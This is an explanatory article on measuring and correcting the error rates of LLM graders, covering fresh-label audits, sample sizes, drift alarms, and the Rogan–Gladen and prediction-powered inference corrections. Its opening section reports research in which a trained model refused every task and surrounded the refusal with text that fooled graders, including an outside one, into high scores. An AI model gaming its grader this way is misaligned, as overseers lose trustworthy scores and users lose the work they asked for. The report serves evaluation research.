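It would be convenient if the grader with the best audit were also the safest to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found otherwise. They trained small graders to imitate a larger reference grader, gpt-oss-120b, then trained models against the small graders. On a fixed test set, a grader with 14 billion parameters that gave its score directly had an agreement of 0.88 with the reference grader. One with 4 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring had 0.86. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa adjusts for chance.)

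Training reversed the order. Models trained against the 14-billion-parameter grader soon got nearly perfect scores from it, while their scores from the reference grader fell. This happened with direct graders of every size, though later with the larger ones. Models trained against the reasoning graders kept improving according to the reference grader as well, which looks like a success.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that every one declined the task and surrounded the refusal with text that misled graders into approving it. Rewriting the reference grader's prompt to target this trick didn't stop it from working. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a grader from outside the experiment, with different questions and a different grading format. On creative writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's outputs to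 Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

A second grader that played no part in training isn't a reliable check on the first, even if it is larger. Models based on two other starting points didn't do as well with GPT-4.1, so the trick may not always transfer this far. But the scores alone didn't distinguish the two cases.

### Recalibrating the reward as the model moves

Some researchers still use the grader and try to keep its scores accurate during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a grader that gives the probability that a maths answer is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against it for 100 steps. They checked all 25,600 outputs from training against an answer key that the grader had no access to.

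The score stayed calibrated, with an average error of 0.074. The mean score was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy from start to finish, so the model didn't learn to inflate it. The model's accuracy on a separate maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when it trained on the answer key.

On a set of 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the same calibration gave answers a mean probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The grader could still tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so the harder problems had mainly made its calibration worse. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the calibration on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They don't report trying this on the hard problems. On code, where the maths calibration also carried over badly, refitting on 100 labels cut the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

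This is encouraging, but the researchers work for the company that built the grader, and they ran each kind of training once. Each run lasted 100 steps, which may be too few for a model to discover the kind of trick seen in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where models needed roughly 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores from the reference grader rose sharply. Maths answers are also harder to fake than essays.

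*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) updates the calibration at every step without new labels. The method gives each output a range of plausible rewards instead of a single score. It sets the range's width using the grader's errors on an old labelled set, giving more weight to items that resemble the model's current outputs (a weighted conformal method). In a toy task where a small model picks one word out of ten, the ranges contained the true reward about 93% of the time, against a target of 90%. The trained models did well on real reasoning problems, but the paper doesn't report how often the ranges contained the true reward there.

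The method assumes that outputs which look alike to the grader are about equally likely to be correct before and after training. The toy task hardly tests this, because the model could only choose words from a list and could not write anything misleading. Training against a grader is most dangerous when the assumption fails, as it did for the model that declined its tasks. The graders scored that model's outputs highly even though they weren't good, which the researchers discovered by reading them. Reweighting old labels would not have revealed the problem.

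## Testing an old audit with fresh labels

In a fresh-label test, people label a random sample of the current workload without relying on the grader's scores. The team then compares the grader's error rates on that sample with the rates from the old audit.

### The procedure

1. Draw outputs at random from the current workload. Keep them apart from any outputs that the team used to write the grader's prompt or set its threshold, because the grader will probably look better on those. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends both precautions.
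2. Record each item's kind and the model that wrote the output, and sample the important groups separately so that small ones get enough labels. If the sample takes a tenth of one group and half of another, each label from the first counts ten times in the overall rates and each label from the second counts twice.
3. Label outputs that the grader passed and outputs that it failed.
4. Hide the grader's verdict from the labellers. People who see it may drift towards it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is.
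5. Compute sensitivity and specificity, overall and within each group, and compare them with the old rates.
6. Decide whether to keep the old rates, using a rule that the team wrote down before seeing the labels.

Some groups of outputs should get more labels than their share of the workload. Kim (2026) shows in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that a study is more efficient if people rate more items of the types for which the grader predicts human ratings poorly. A team can also group outputs by how confident the answering model said it was. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), models' stated confidence was miscalibrated on two sets of exam-style questions, but sampling by confidence level still estimated the models' overall accuracy with little bias.

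*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) shows why it helps to check different kinds of item separately. The grader judged whether a model's text revealed a sensitive diagnosis. An annotator who couldn't see its verdicts labelled 300 random outputs, 50 for each of six diagnoses, and agreed with the grader on 85% of them. An annotator then reviewed the positive verdicts that rested on symptoms alone, and overturned 890 of the 1,084 on the model's outputs (82%). This high error rate wasn't apparent from the overall agreement figure. The second check covered only positive verdicts, though, so it couldn't find diagnoses that the grader had missed.

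### Labelling only one verdict

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct. The grader passes 720 of the correct outputs and 40 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80. What an audit finds depends on which outputs people label:

| Outputs labelled | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Incorrect, passed | Incorrect, failed | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
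|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 72 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Passed only | 720 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Failed only | 0 | 80 | 0 | 160 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All passed, a tenth of failed | 720 | 8 | 40 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| All failed, a tenth of passed | 72 | 80 | 4 | 160 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

A specificity of exactly zero would look wrong, but the figures in the last two rows are plausible enough that they could easily end up in a report. A team would get the bottom row if it rechecked every output the grader flags as bad and spot-checked the rest.

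Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises because doctors are reluctant to run an invasive reference test on someone whose first test looked fine. For example, men usually have a prostate biopsy only if their prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only the positive results overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. If "positive" means the grader passed the output, this is the pattern in the fourth row.

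A team that knows how often it sampled each verdict can correct for this. In the bottom row, each label on a passed output stands for ten outputs, so the 4 incorrect ones become 40, and specificity is 160 / 200 = 0.80 again. But the estimate now depends heavily on those four outputs. Another random tenth of the passed outputs could easily contain two or seven incorrect ones, which would give a specificity of 0.89 or 0.70. A similar result appears in a simulation study of the medical version, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*.

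Assuming the grader was right about unlabelled outputs is worse. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes this problem in literature searches, where people read the full text of a paper only if at least one screener let it through. The status of papers that every screener rejected is therefore unknown, and the study warns against automatically counting them as correct rejections. Checking one verdict less rigorously than the other can also distort the results, for example when experts label the outputs the grader failed and a second LLM labels those it passed.

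A team can measure the share of passed outputs that are correct by labeling only those outputs. Here that share is 720 / 760, or 95%. This may be all the team needs if it only wants to know how good its shipped outputs are.

### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the old specificity was 0.90 and the team wants to notice if it has fallen to 0.80. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If s₀ is the old rate and s₁ the new one, the number of incorrect outputs needed is

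n = ( 1.96·√(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84·√(s₁(1 − s₁)) )² / (s₀ − s₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these rates, n = (0.588 + 0.336)² / 0.01, or about 86. Only incorrect outputs count towards specificity, so if a fifth of the workload's outputs are incorrect, the team needs to label about 86 / 0.2 = 430 randomly chosen outputs.

| New specificity | Incorrect outputs needed | Labels if 50% are wrong | Labels if 20% are wrong | Labels if 5% are wrong |
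|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24 | 48 | 120 | 480 |
| 0.80 | 86 | 172 | 430 | 1,720 |
| 0.85 | 316 | 632 | 1,580 | 6,320 |

A random sample from a better model contains fewer incorrect outputs, so the test needs more labels. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare conditions. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which concerns tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, calculates that a study needing 158 people with the deficiency must test 790 people where 20% have it and 1,580 where 10% do.

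A precise estimate of specificity requires labelling many passed outputs, because they include all the errors that the grader missed. Labelling extra failed outputs finds incorrect ones faster, since two thirds of them are incorrect in the example above, compared with 5% of the passed ones, but it only finds errors that the grader caught.

Noticing a change also takes fewer labels than measuring the new rate well. The formula in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a sample of about 246 incorrect outputs to estimate a specificity near 0.80 within ±0.05. If a fifth of outputs are wrong, getting that many requires labeling about 1,230 random outputs.

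All these figures treat the old rate as known exactly, which is reasonable only if the old audit was large. If the old rate of 0.90 came from 100 incorrect outputs, the new sample needs about 428 incorrect outputs instead of 86, which takes about 2,140 random labels. If it came from fewer than about 71 incorrect outputs, the old estimate is too uncertain for any number of fresh labels to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.80.

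*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* suggests a minimum of 30 human labels per condition for correcting an average score. That is far too few for this test, because if a fifth of outputs are wrong, 30 labels would cover only about six wrong outputs.

### Reading the result

Suppose the fresh sample contains 86 incorrect outputs and the grader catches 74 of them, so measured specificity is 0.86. That is not significantly different from 0.90, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.92, so the result is consistent with both no change and a drop of 13 points. If true specificity had fallen to 0.85, a test of this size would miss the change nearly two times in three. A nonsignificant result is therefore good evidence only against changes that the test was large enough to detect.

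It is often better to test whether the grader is still good enough. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort Diagnostic Accuracy Study* describes the usual practice in medicine, which is to set minimums for sensitivity and specificity and accept a diagnostic test only if both rates are significantly above them. A small sample then makes the grader less likely to pass instead of more likely. If the grader's true specificity is 0.90, an audit needs about 108 incorrect outputs to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.80. The old audit's sampling error also no longer matters, because the comparison doesn't use the old rate.

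A team that wants to show that nothing has changed can set a band of differences too small to matter and check that the whole interval lies inside it. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a common band of ±0.18 in log-odds. For a specificity of 0.90, that means roughly 0.88 to 0.92. Even if the new estimate were exactly 0.90, fitting the interval inside that band would take more than 1,300 incorrect outputs, so most teams will have to choose a wider one.

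A significant result can show that something changed without showing how much. Shihab and Afrin detected a change in 71 of their 336 cross-subject transfers, but their lower limit on the size of the shift was above zero in only 16 cases, and in only three after they corrected for the number of tests.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a team tests ten unchanged groups at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is about 40%. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups keeps that chance to at most 5%, but the team then needs more labels per group to detect a change of the same size.

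If a rate has changed, the team should replace the old rate with the new one for the affected groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* also advises against using the grader if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is below 0.2. The team should then either rely on the human labels alone or improve the grader and test it again on separate data. The human labels may be enough even when the correlation is higher. With 430 random labels and a true accuracy of 0.80, they estimate accuracy to within about four percentage points without the grader or the old audit.

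### The mean-residual test

Many graders give a score instead of a pass or fail, so they have no single sensitivity or specificity to compare. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test whether a given score still means the same thing. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a base system, have the grader score its responses, and get trusted labels for some of them.
2. Fit a map f from the grader's score to the expected trusted label. The map can never go down as the score goes up, although the method can also adjust for the length of the response, since graders often favour long ones.
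3. Have the grader score a new system's responses, and get trusted labels for a random sample of them.
4. For each labelled response, compute the residual, which is the trusted label minus f(score). If the map predicts 0.7 and the trusted label is 0.5, the residual is −0.2.
5. Test whether the mean residual is zero. If it isn't, refit the map for the new system or don't report an absolute score for it.

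The test works because the mean residual is exactly the error in the new system's estimated average:

true average − average of f(score) = mean residual

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary prompt. The others were a second run of the same system, the same model with an unusual prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to confuse and mislead the user. The second run, the unusual prompt and the larger model all passed the test. The deliberately unhelpful system failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the map's estimate of its quality was much too high to use. The ranking was still usable because the grader placed that system last.

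The trusted labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, not from people. The grader was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, and both received the same instructions. The results show that the test can detect when a cheap model stops predicting an expensive model's labels. If both models overrated the same bad responses, the residuals would not show it.

A system designed to mislead is also easy to detect. The researchers labelled a quarter of the responses in this experiment, but they recommend 50 to 200 labels per system in practice. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2, the test would usually detect a shift of 0.08 with 50 labels and 0.04 with 200.

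A smaller experiment on programming problems is more convincing because its trusted labels came from unit tests. The base system was GPT-4o, whose code passed 87.4% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, the mean residual was −0.065. That code actually passed 80.9% of the time, so the map would have put it at about 87.4%, level with GPT-4o. A shift of that size is easy to overlook. Landesberg and Narayan attribute it to the model grading itself. With only one such pairing, it is hard to tell whether the grader scored its own style too highly or missed mistakes that it would also have made.

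#### What a pass or a failure means

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the map is 0.1 too low on code and 0.1 too high on law, and the workload is half of each, the mean residual is zero and the test passes. If the workload later becomes 80% law, the map will overstate quality by 0.06 on average, even though nothing changed within either subject. Landesberg and Narayan call a zero mean necessary but not sufficient, and suggest checking the residuals within subgroups and within bands of the predicted score.

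A failure doesn't prove that the grader's sensitivity or specificity has changed. Take the grader that passes 90% of correct outputs and fails 70% of incorrect ones, and treat its verdict as a score with two values. On a system that is right half the time, 75% of passed outputs and 12.5% of failed ones are correct, so those become the map's two predictions. On a system that is right 90% of the time, the grader passes 84% of outputs, and the map predicts an accuracy of

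0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.65

The mean residual is +0.25, although both error rates are unchanged. Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in their own method. When they fitted the map on data in which 30% or 70% of the labels were positive and applied it to data with about 51%, the estimates were off by 0.14 in one direction or the other. A team whose audit fails the test should therefore check the error rates before deciding how to correct the score.

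### Groups with few labels

Splitting a sample by kind of item and source model soon leaves some groups with very few incorrect outputs. Suppose a grader's overall specificity is 0.88, but it catches only 5 of 8 incorrect outputs in French. Using 0.63 as the French rate relies too heavily on eight outputs, but using 0.88 ignores them.

Partial pooling is a compromise. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall rate, and pulls hardest on the groups with the least data. A simple version adds some imaginary outputs to each group at the overall rate. With 20 of these, the French estimate is

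(5 + 20 × 0.88) / (8 + 20) = 0.81

If the grader had caught 50 of 80 incorrect French outputs instead, the same formula would give 0.68, much closer to the raw 0.63.

A full statistical model estimates from the data how strongly to pull the small groups' rates towards the overall rate. The pull is strong if the groups with plenty of labels all have similar rates, and weaker if their rates differ widely. Dubois and colleagues use such a model to compare graders. It treats each grader's leniency as a draw from a bell curve for its type, human or automated. Scores from other graders of the same type then help to estimate the leniency of graders with few scores.

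Their examples use simulated scores and pool across graders rather than kinds of item, but the same structure works for subjects or languages. Their statistical models can also include a separate effect for each pairing of grader and source model, to estimate whether a grader is unusually lenient towards one model's outputs.

Pooling can hide poor performance in the groups that matter most. If French is the one language that the grader handles badly, the pooled 0.81 is too optimistic for French, and the narrower interval makes the mistake harder to notice. When there is a specific reason to suspect a group, collecting more labels from it and reporting its rate separately is safer.

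### Alarms that need no new labels

Fresh labels are expensive, so between tests it makes sense to watch for signs of trouble that don't require them, such as a change in the distribution of the grader's scores. Landesberg and Narayan suggest raising an alarm if more than 5% of new scores fall outside the range that the trusted labels covered, because no labels support the map there. In their programming experiment, 31% of a deliberately bad system's outputs scored below the base system's 10th percentile. Watching the prompts would not have revealed this change, because every system worked on the same problems.

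Such an alarm would probably have missed the errors GPT-4o-mini made when grading its own code. The map gave that code about the same average as GPT-4o's, so the errors made the scores look normal. As with the pass rate, a change in the distribution is a good reason to collect labels, but they may still be needed when it stays the same.

A second kind of alarm reuses old labels. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current grader rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs at regular intervals. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, any lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels must come from the grader. This can reveal that a provider has replaced the model without saying so, but not that the workload has changed, because the fixed set contains none of the new outputs.

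The alarm was more reliable with a larger fixed set and more frequent re-scoring. Li simulated replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 fixed outputs and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, the alarm detected the replacement in only 7% of runs. With 200 outputs and one re-scoring for every five items, it detected the replacement in every run on one dataset and in 83% of runs on another.

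Averages can also hide changes in individual scores. The average for correctness moved by less than 0.01 after the replacement, although the two models gave different scores to about 30% of the outputs. Some of those differences may be ordinary noise between runs, but an alarm on the average doesn't separate noise from real changes. A team that reruns a changed grader on old outputs should therefore compare the verdicts item by item.

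Checking an alarm continuously also raises the risk of false alarms. When nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs, and a dashboard may run it again with every new item. Li found that on streams where nothing changed, this common practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the grader hasn't changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and can never go into debt. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%, however often anyone checks. Raising an alarm at ten units therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. With a stricter threshold to account for testing several scores at once, the method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each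 dataset.

### When to test again

Some events should trigger a new test straight away:

- When a new model starts writing the outputs, label a sample of that model's outputs before publishing its score. A pass for one model doesn't cover the next.
- When the grader's version, prompt or threshold changes, rerun it on the old labelled outputs before paying for new labels.
- When a new group of users arrives, or the grader is to cover a new language or subject, sample that group separately. In a sample of the whole workload, a small group may contribute only a handful of incorrect outputs.
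- When the rubric or the labellers' instructions change, relabel some old outputs as well.
- When a team starts to select or train on the grader's scores, sample from the outputs that survive selection, and repeat the test as training goes on.

Providers and users don't always announce changes, so testing on a schedule is also worthwhile. Scheduled tests can raise false alarms too. In a year when nothing changes, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one. Testing less often, or using a method like Li's, reduces that risk.

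Labeling a few random outputs each week is useful, but it detects changes slowly. If a team labels ten a week and a fifth of outputs are wrong, it takes 43 weeks to collect the 86 incorrect outputs needed to notice specificity falling from 0.90 to 0.80. The team may have changed models several times by then, so a known change, such as a new model, needs its own batch of labels.

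## Correcting a score when only the share of correct answers has changed

Suppose a team has audited a grader on 150 correct outputs and 50 incorrect ones. The team picked outputs at random within each group but chose the group sizes itself, so the three-to-one mix may not match the workload. The grader passed 135 of the correct outputs and 15 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. The grader then passes 6,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the workload. If the workload differs from the audit only in its share of correct outputs, the team can use the pass rate to calculate that share, which is 0.50. Several common methods give a different answer.

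### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The pass rate is a straight line in true accuracy, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The numerator is how far the pass rate is above 1 − q0, which is what the pass rate would be if every output were wrong. The denominator is Youden's J, the slope of the line. In the example, 1 − q0 is 0.3 and the actual pass rate is 0.3 higher, so the corrected score is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50.

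The formula comes from disease screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies it to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, 208 of 221 infected people tested positive and 31 of 32 uninfected people tested negative. With those rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

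The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because only 32 uninfected people took part in the validation study. The corrected prevalence would be 5.7% if the test had wrongly flagged none of them and −1% if it had flagged two.

The formula can give a negative result because it doesn't keep θ between 0 and 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the pass rate has to lie between 0.3 and 0.9. A pass rate of 0.25 on a large workload would mean that the audit estimated the rates badly or that they have since changed. The code that Lee and colleagues provide replaces a negative estimate with 0, so checking the estimate before that step can reveal the problem. The formula can't be used when J is 0, because the pass rate is then the same whatever the true accuracy.

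### How uncertain the corrected score is

The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs in the workload, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the audit. The first term is sampling error in the pass rate. The second is error in the estimated specificity, which matters more when many outputs are incorrect, and the third is error in the estimated sensitivity, which matters more when many are correct. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, so if the numerator is the same, the corrected score has nine times the variance with a J of 0.2 as with a J of 0.6.

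In the example, the three terms are 0.000024, 0.00105 and 0.00015. The corrected score is 0.50, with a 95% margin of ±0.11. About 86% of the variance comes from the 50 incorrect outputs in the audit. Grading a million outputs instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the margin. For small audits, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval slightly by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two error-rate estimates.

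They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between incorrect and correct outputs:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − q0) / (1 − q1) )

The team first labels a pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates. For the example's grader, the rule would put 107 of the 200 labels on incorrect outputs and 93 on correct ones. This cuts the margin from ±0.11 to ±0.09, but an even split would do almost as well. The rule helps more when the pass rate is far from one half. If only 10% of outputs are correct, the pass rate is 0.36 and the rule puts 151 labels on incorrect outputs, which makes the interval about 18% shorter than an even split would.

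The rule is easy to follow when a team has an answer key or many outputs that are already labelled. But if the team would have to label hundreds of extra outputs to find enough incorrect ones, and then discard the surplus, it is better off using all of its labels.

### Graders with more than two grades

Many graders use a scale, such as 1 to 5. The same idea then needs a confusion matrix, which records how often outputs of each true grade receive each possible grade. For every grade a,

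share given grade a = sum over b of P(given a | truly b) × (share truly b)

The left-hand side comes from the workload and the probabilities come from the audit. That leaves one equation and one unknown per grade, so the team can solve for the true shares. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation because it treats the predictor as a black box. It works even if the predictor is biased. Epidemiologists had used a version of it in 1966. With two grades, it is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

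The method requires the audit to contain examples of every true grade that occurs in the workload. The matrix must also be invertible, which it isn't if, for example, the grader treats "good" and "excellent" answers identically. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such grades or using the grader's probabilities in place of its single best guess.

Lipton and colleagues then convert the solution into weights by dividing each grade's share of the workload by its share of the audit. In the two-grade example, a correct audit output gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 and an incorrect one gets 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. They use these weights to retrain a classifier for the new population, but a team with an audit can also use them to update its other figures. For instance, 90% of the outputs the grader passed in the audit were correct, and reweighting lowers this to 75%.

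Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened only adds noise, so Lipton and colleagues suggest first running their test on the pass rates. In the example, the grader passed 75% of the audit sample and 60% of the workload. With 200 audited outputs, the audit's pass rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 15-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the test detected shifts more reliably when the predictor was better trained.

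Correction requires more labels when the grader uses more grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that sorted 1,000 conference papers into six grades and avoided the extremes. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one, and 157 an "accept" when 200 did. Correction with 200 labelled papers brought these counts to 265 and 195 on average. The number of "weak rejects", which should have been 300, went from 322 to 280, so it was off by about as much as before. The corrected counts also varied about two to five times as much between runs as the uncorrected ones. With six grades, there are 30 separate rates to estimate, and some of the grades were rare.

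### Using scores instead of verdicts

A pass-or-fail verdict discards information. A grader that scores one output 0.95 and another 0.55 passes both, although the second is much more likely to be wrong. Maximum-likelihood estimation can use the scores themselves:

1. Calibrate the scores on the audit, so that each score is the probability that an output is correct given the audit's mix.
2. Take the audit's accuracy as a first guess at the workload's accuracy.
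3. Adjust every score in the workload to that guess, multiplying its odds by the odds of the guess divided by the odds of the audit's accuracy.
4. Average the adjusted scores to get a new guess, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it stops changing.

Suppose the grader gives only pass or fail verdicts. In the audit, 90% of passed outputs and 30% of failed ones were correct, so they get scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The successive estimates for the workload are 0.66, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.54, and they converge to 0.50. This is the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so repeated updating gains nothing when the grader gives only verdicts.

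In experiments on simulated data and images, Garg, Wu and colleagues (*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, 2020) found that maximum likelihood did about as well as the confusion-matrix method with verdicts alone. With finer scores, its average squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, and the advantage was greatest for large shifts.

This gain depends on two further conditions. First, the scores must be calibrated on the audit. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the estimate's error is proportional to the miscalibration multiplied by the size of the shift. LLM graders' raw scores are often miscalibrated, as they were in Afrin and Shihab's experiments. Second, the full distribution of scores must be the same as in the audit, both for correct outputs and for incorrect ones. A grader could become more confident in its passes while keeping the same sensitivity and specificity, which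 would distort this method's estimate but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, applying maximum likelihood directly to the grader's verdicts. Its constrained estimate uses the grader's true- and false-positive rates, and one version allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

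Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure how far the predictions are off on average in a labelled sample, then subtract that from the average prediction on everything else. For a pass-or-fail grader,

estimate = workload pass rate − (pass rate in labelled sample − share correct in labelled sample)

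Suppose the team labels 200 outputs drawn at random from the current workload. It should find that about 100 are correct and that the grader passed about 120. The grader's pass rate is therefore 0.10 too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

This works for any grader, however bad, provided that the labelled outputs come from the same distribution as the rest. In one of the paper's examples, researchers needed 189 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms when they used an image classifier, and 449 when they didn't. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data, so a team shouldn't use the same labels to tune the grader's prompt.

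A poor grader can make PPI less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight λ. Its estimate is the share correct in the labelled sample, plus λ times the grader's pass rate on the workload minus its pass rate on the sample. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ estimates the λ that minimizes the variance, so with enough labels it is essentially never less precise than the human labels alone or ordinary PPI. It still requires the labelled sample and the workload to come from the same distribution.

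### Five answers from one audit

If the team has no fresh labels, it may be tempted to put the old audit into these formulas. Lee and colleagues compare five estimators and what each one assumes. For the example, they give:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 6,000 / 10,000 | 0.60 | Pass rate and true accuracy on the workload |
| Audit mean | 150 / 200 | 0.75 | True accuracy in audit and workload |
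| PPI with the old audit | 0.60 − (0.75 − 0.75) | 0.60 | Average gap between pass rate and true accuracy |
| Conditional calibration | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.66 | Share correct among passed outputs, and among failed ones |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 | 0.50 | Sensitivity and specificity |

PPI makes no correction here because this grader's two kinds of error cancel out at the audit's accuracy of 0.75. Conditional calibration takes the shares of passed and failed outputs that were correct in the audit (90% and 30%) and applies them to the workload. PPI++ with the old audit also gives about 0.66.

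The last four methods in the table are closely related. Each one is the PPI++ formula with a different λ: 0 for the audit mean, 0.6 for conditional calibration, 1 for PPI and 1/J, or 1.67, for Rogan–Gladen. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the error in the estimate is, apart from sampling error,

(1 − λJ) × (audit accuracy − workload accuracy)

The estimate's bias is zero for every workload only when λ = 1/J. If J = 0.6, a 25-point fall in accuracy lowers the grader's pass rate by only 15 points, and multiplying by 1/J recovers the full 25. PPI subtracts only the 15 points, so its estimate is too high by 10 points, or 40% of the fall in accuracy.

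The right answer depends on which assumption about the shift holds. Suppose the workload has a lower pass rate only because the team has already shipped a random selection of the passed outputs. Then 90% of the remaining passed outputs are still correct, so the true accuracy is 0.66 and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is wrong. The pass rate is 0.60 in both cases, so the team can't choose between the estimates without knowing how the workload came about.

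### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues simulated the example's grader with 1,000 outputs to grade and 200 labelled outputs for the audit. They held the workload's accuracy at 0.50, varied the audit sample's from 0.25 to 0.75, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased at every audit accuracy. With an audit accuracy of 0.25, the formulas give 0.25 for the audit mean, 0.32 for conditional calibration and 0.40 for PPI.

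This confirms the algebra, but the simulation keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed by design, so it can't show whether real graders behave this way.

Their test on real data used votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They estimated the win rates of six models over 100 random splits, using a tenth of the votes as the audit and the rest as the workload. The correction removed nearly all of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Because the splits were random, the audit and the workload had the same base rate on average, so the test is weak evidence of how well the correction works with an old audit, when the base rate may have changed.

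The correction can add enough noise to make a ranking worse. GPT-4.1's raw win rates ranked all six models correctly in 86% of splits, but the corrected win rates did so in only 46%. When the audit used 40% of the votes, the correction helped, raising the share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the correction raised that share from 0% to 37% even with the smaller audit.

### Whether the grader is worth using

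If people have to label outputs anyway, the team could report the share those people mark correct. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of labels to estimate a grader's error rates. They estimated those rates for seven graders on Chatbot Arena and found that human labels alone would have been more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate for every grader, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to matching them. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, the estimate using GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than human labels alone, so the result depends on the task as well as the grader.

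A grader with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are above 0.854, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are correct. If both are 0.9, the grader helps only when true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83.

However, this finding has as much to do with the Rogan–Gladen formula as with the graders. Chen and colleagues prove that when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the workload, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. PPI++ is more precise still, and for pass-or-fail verdicts no other standard estimator beats it in large samples. With 200 fresh labels from the example's workload, the 95% margins are:

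| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
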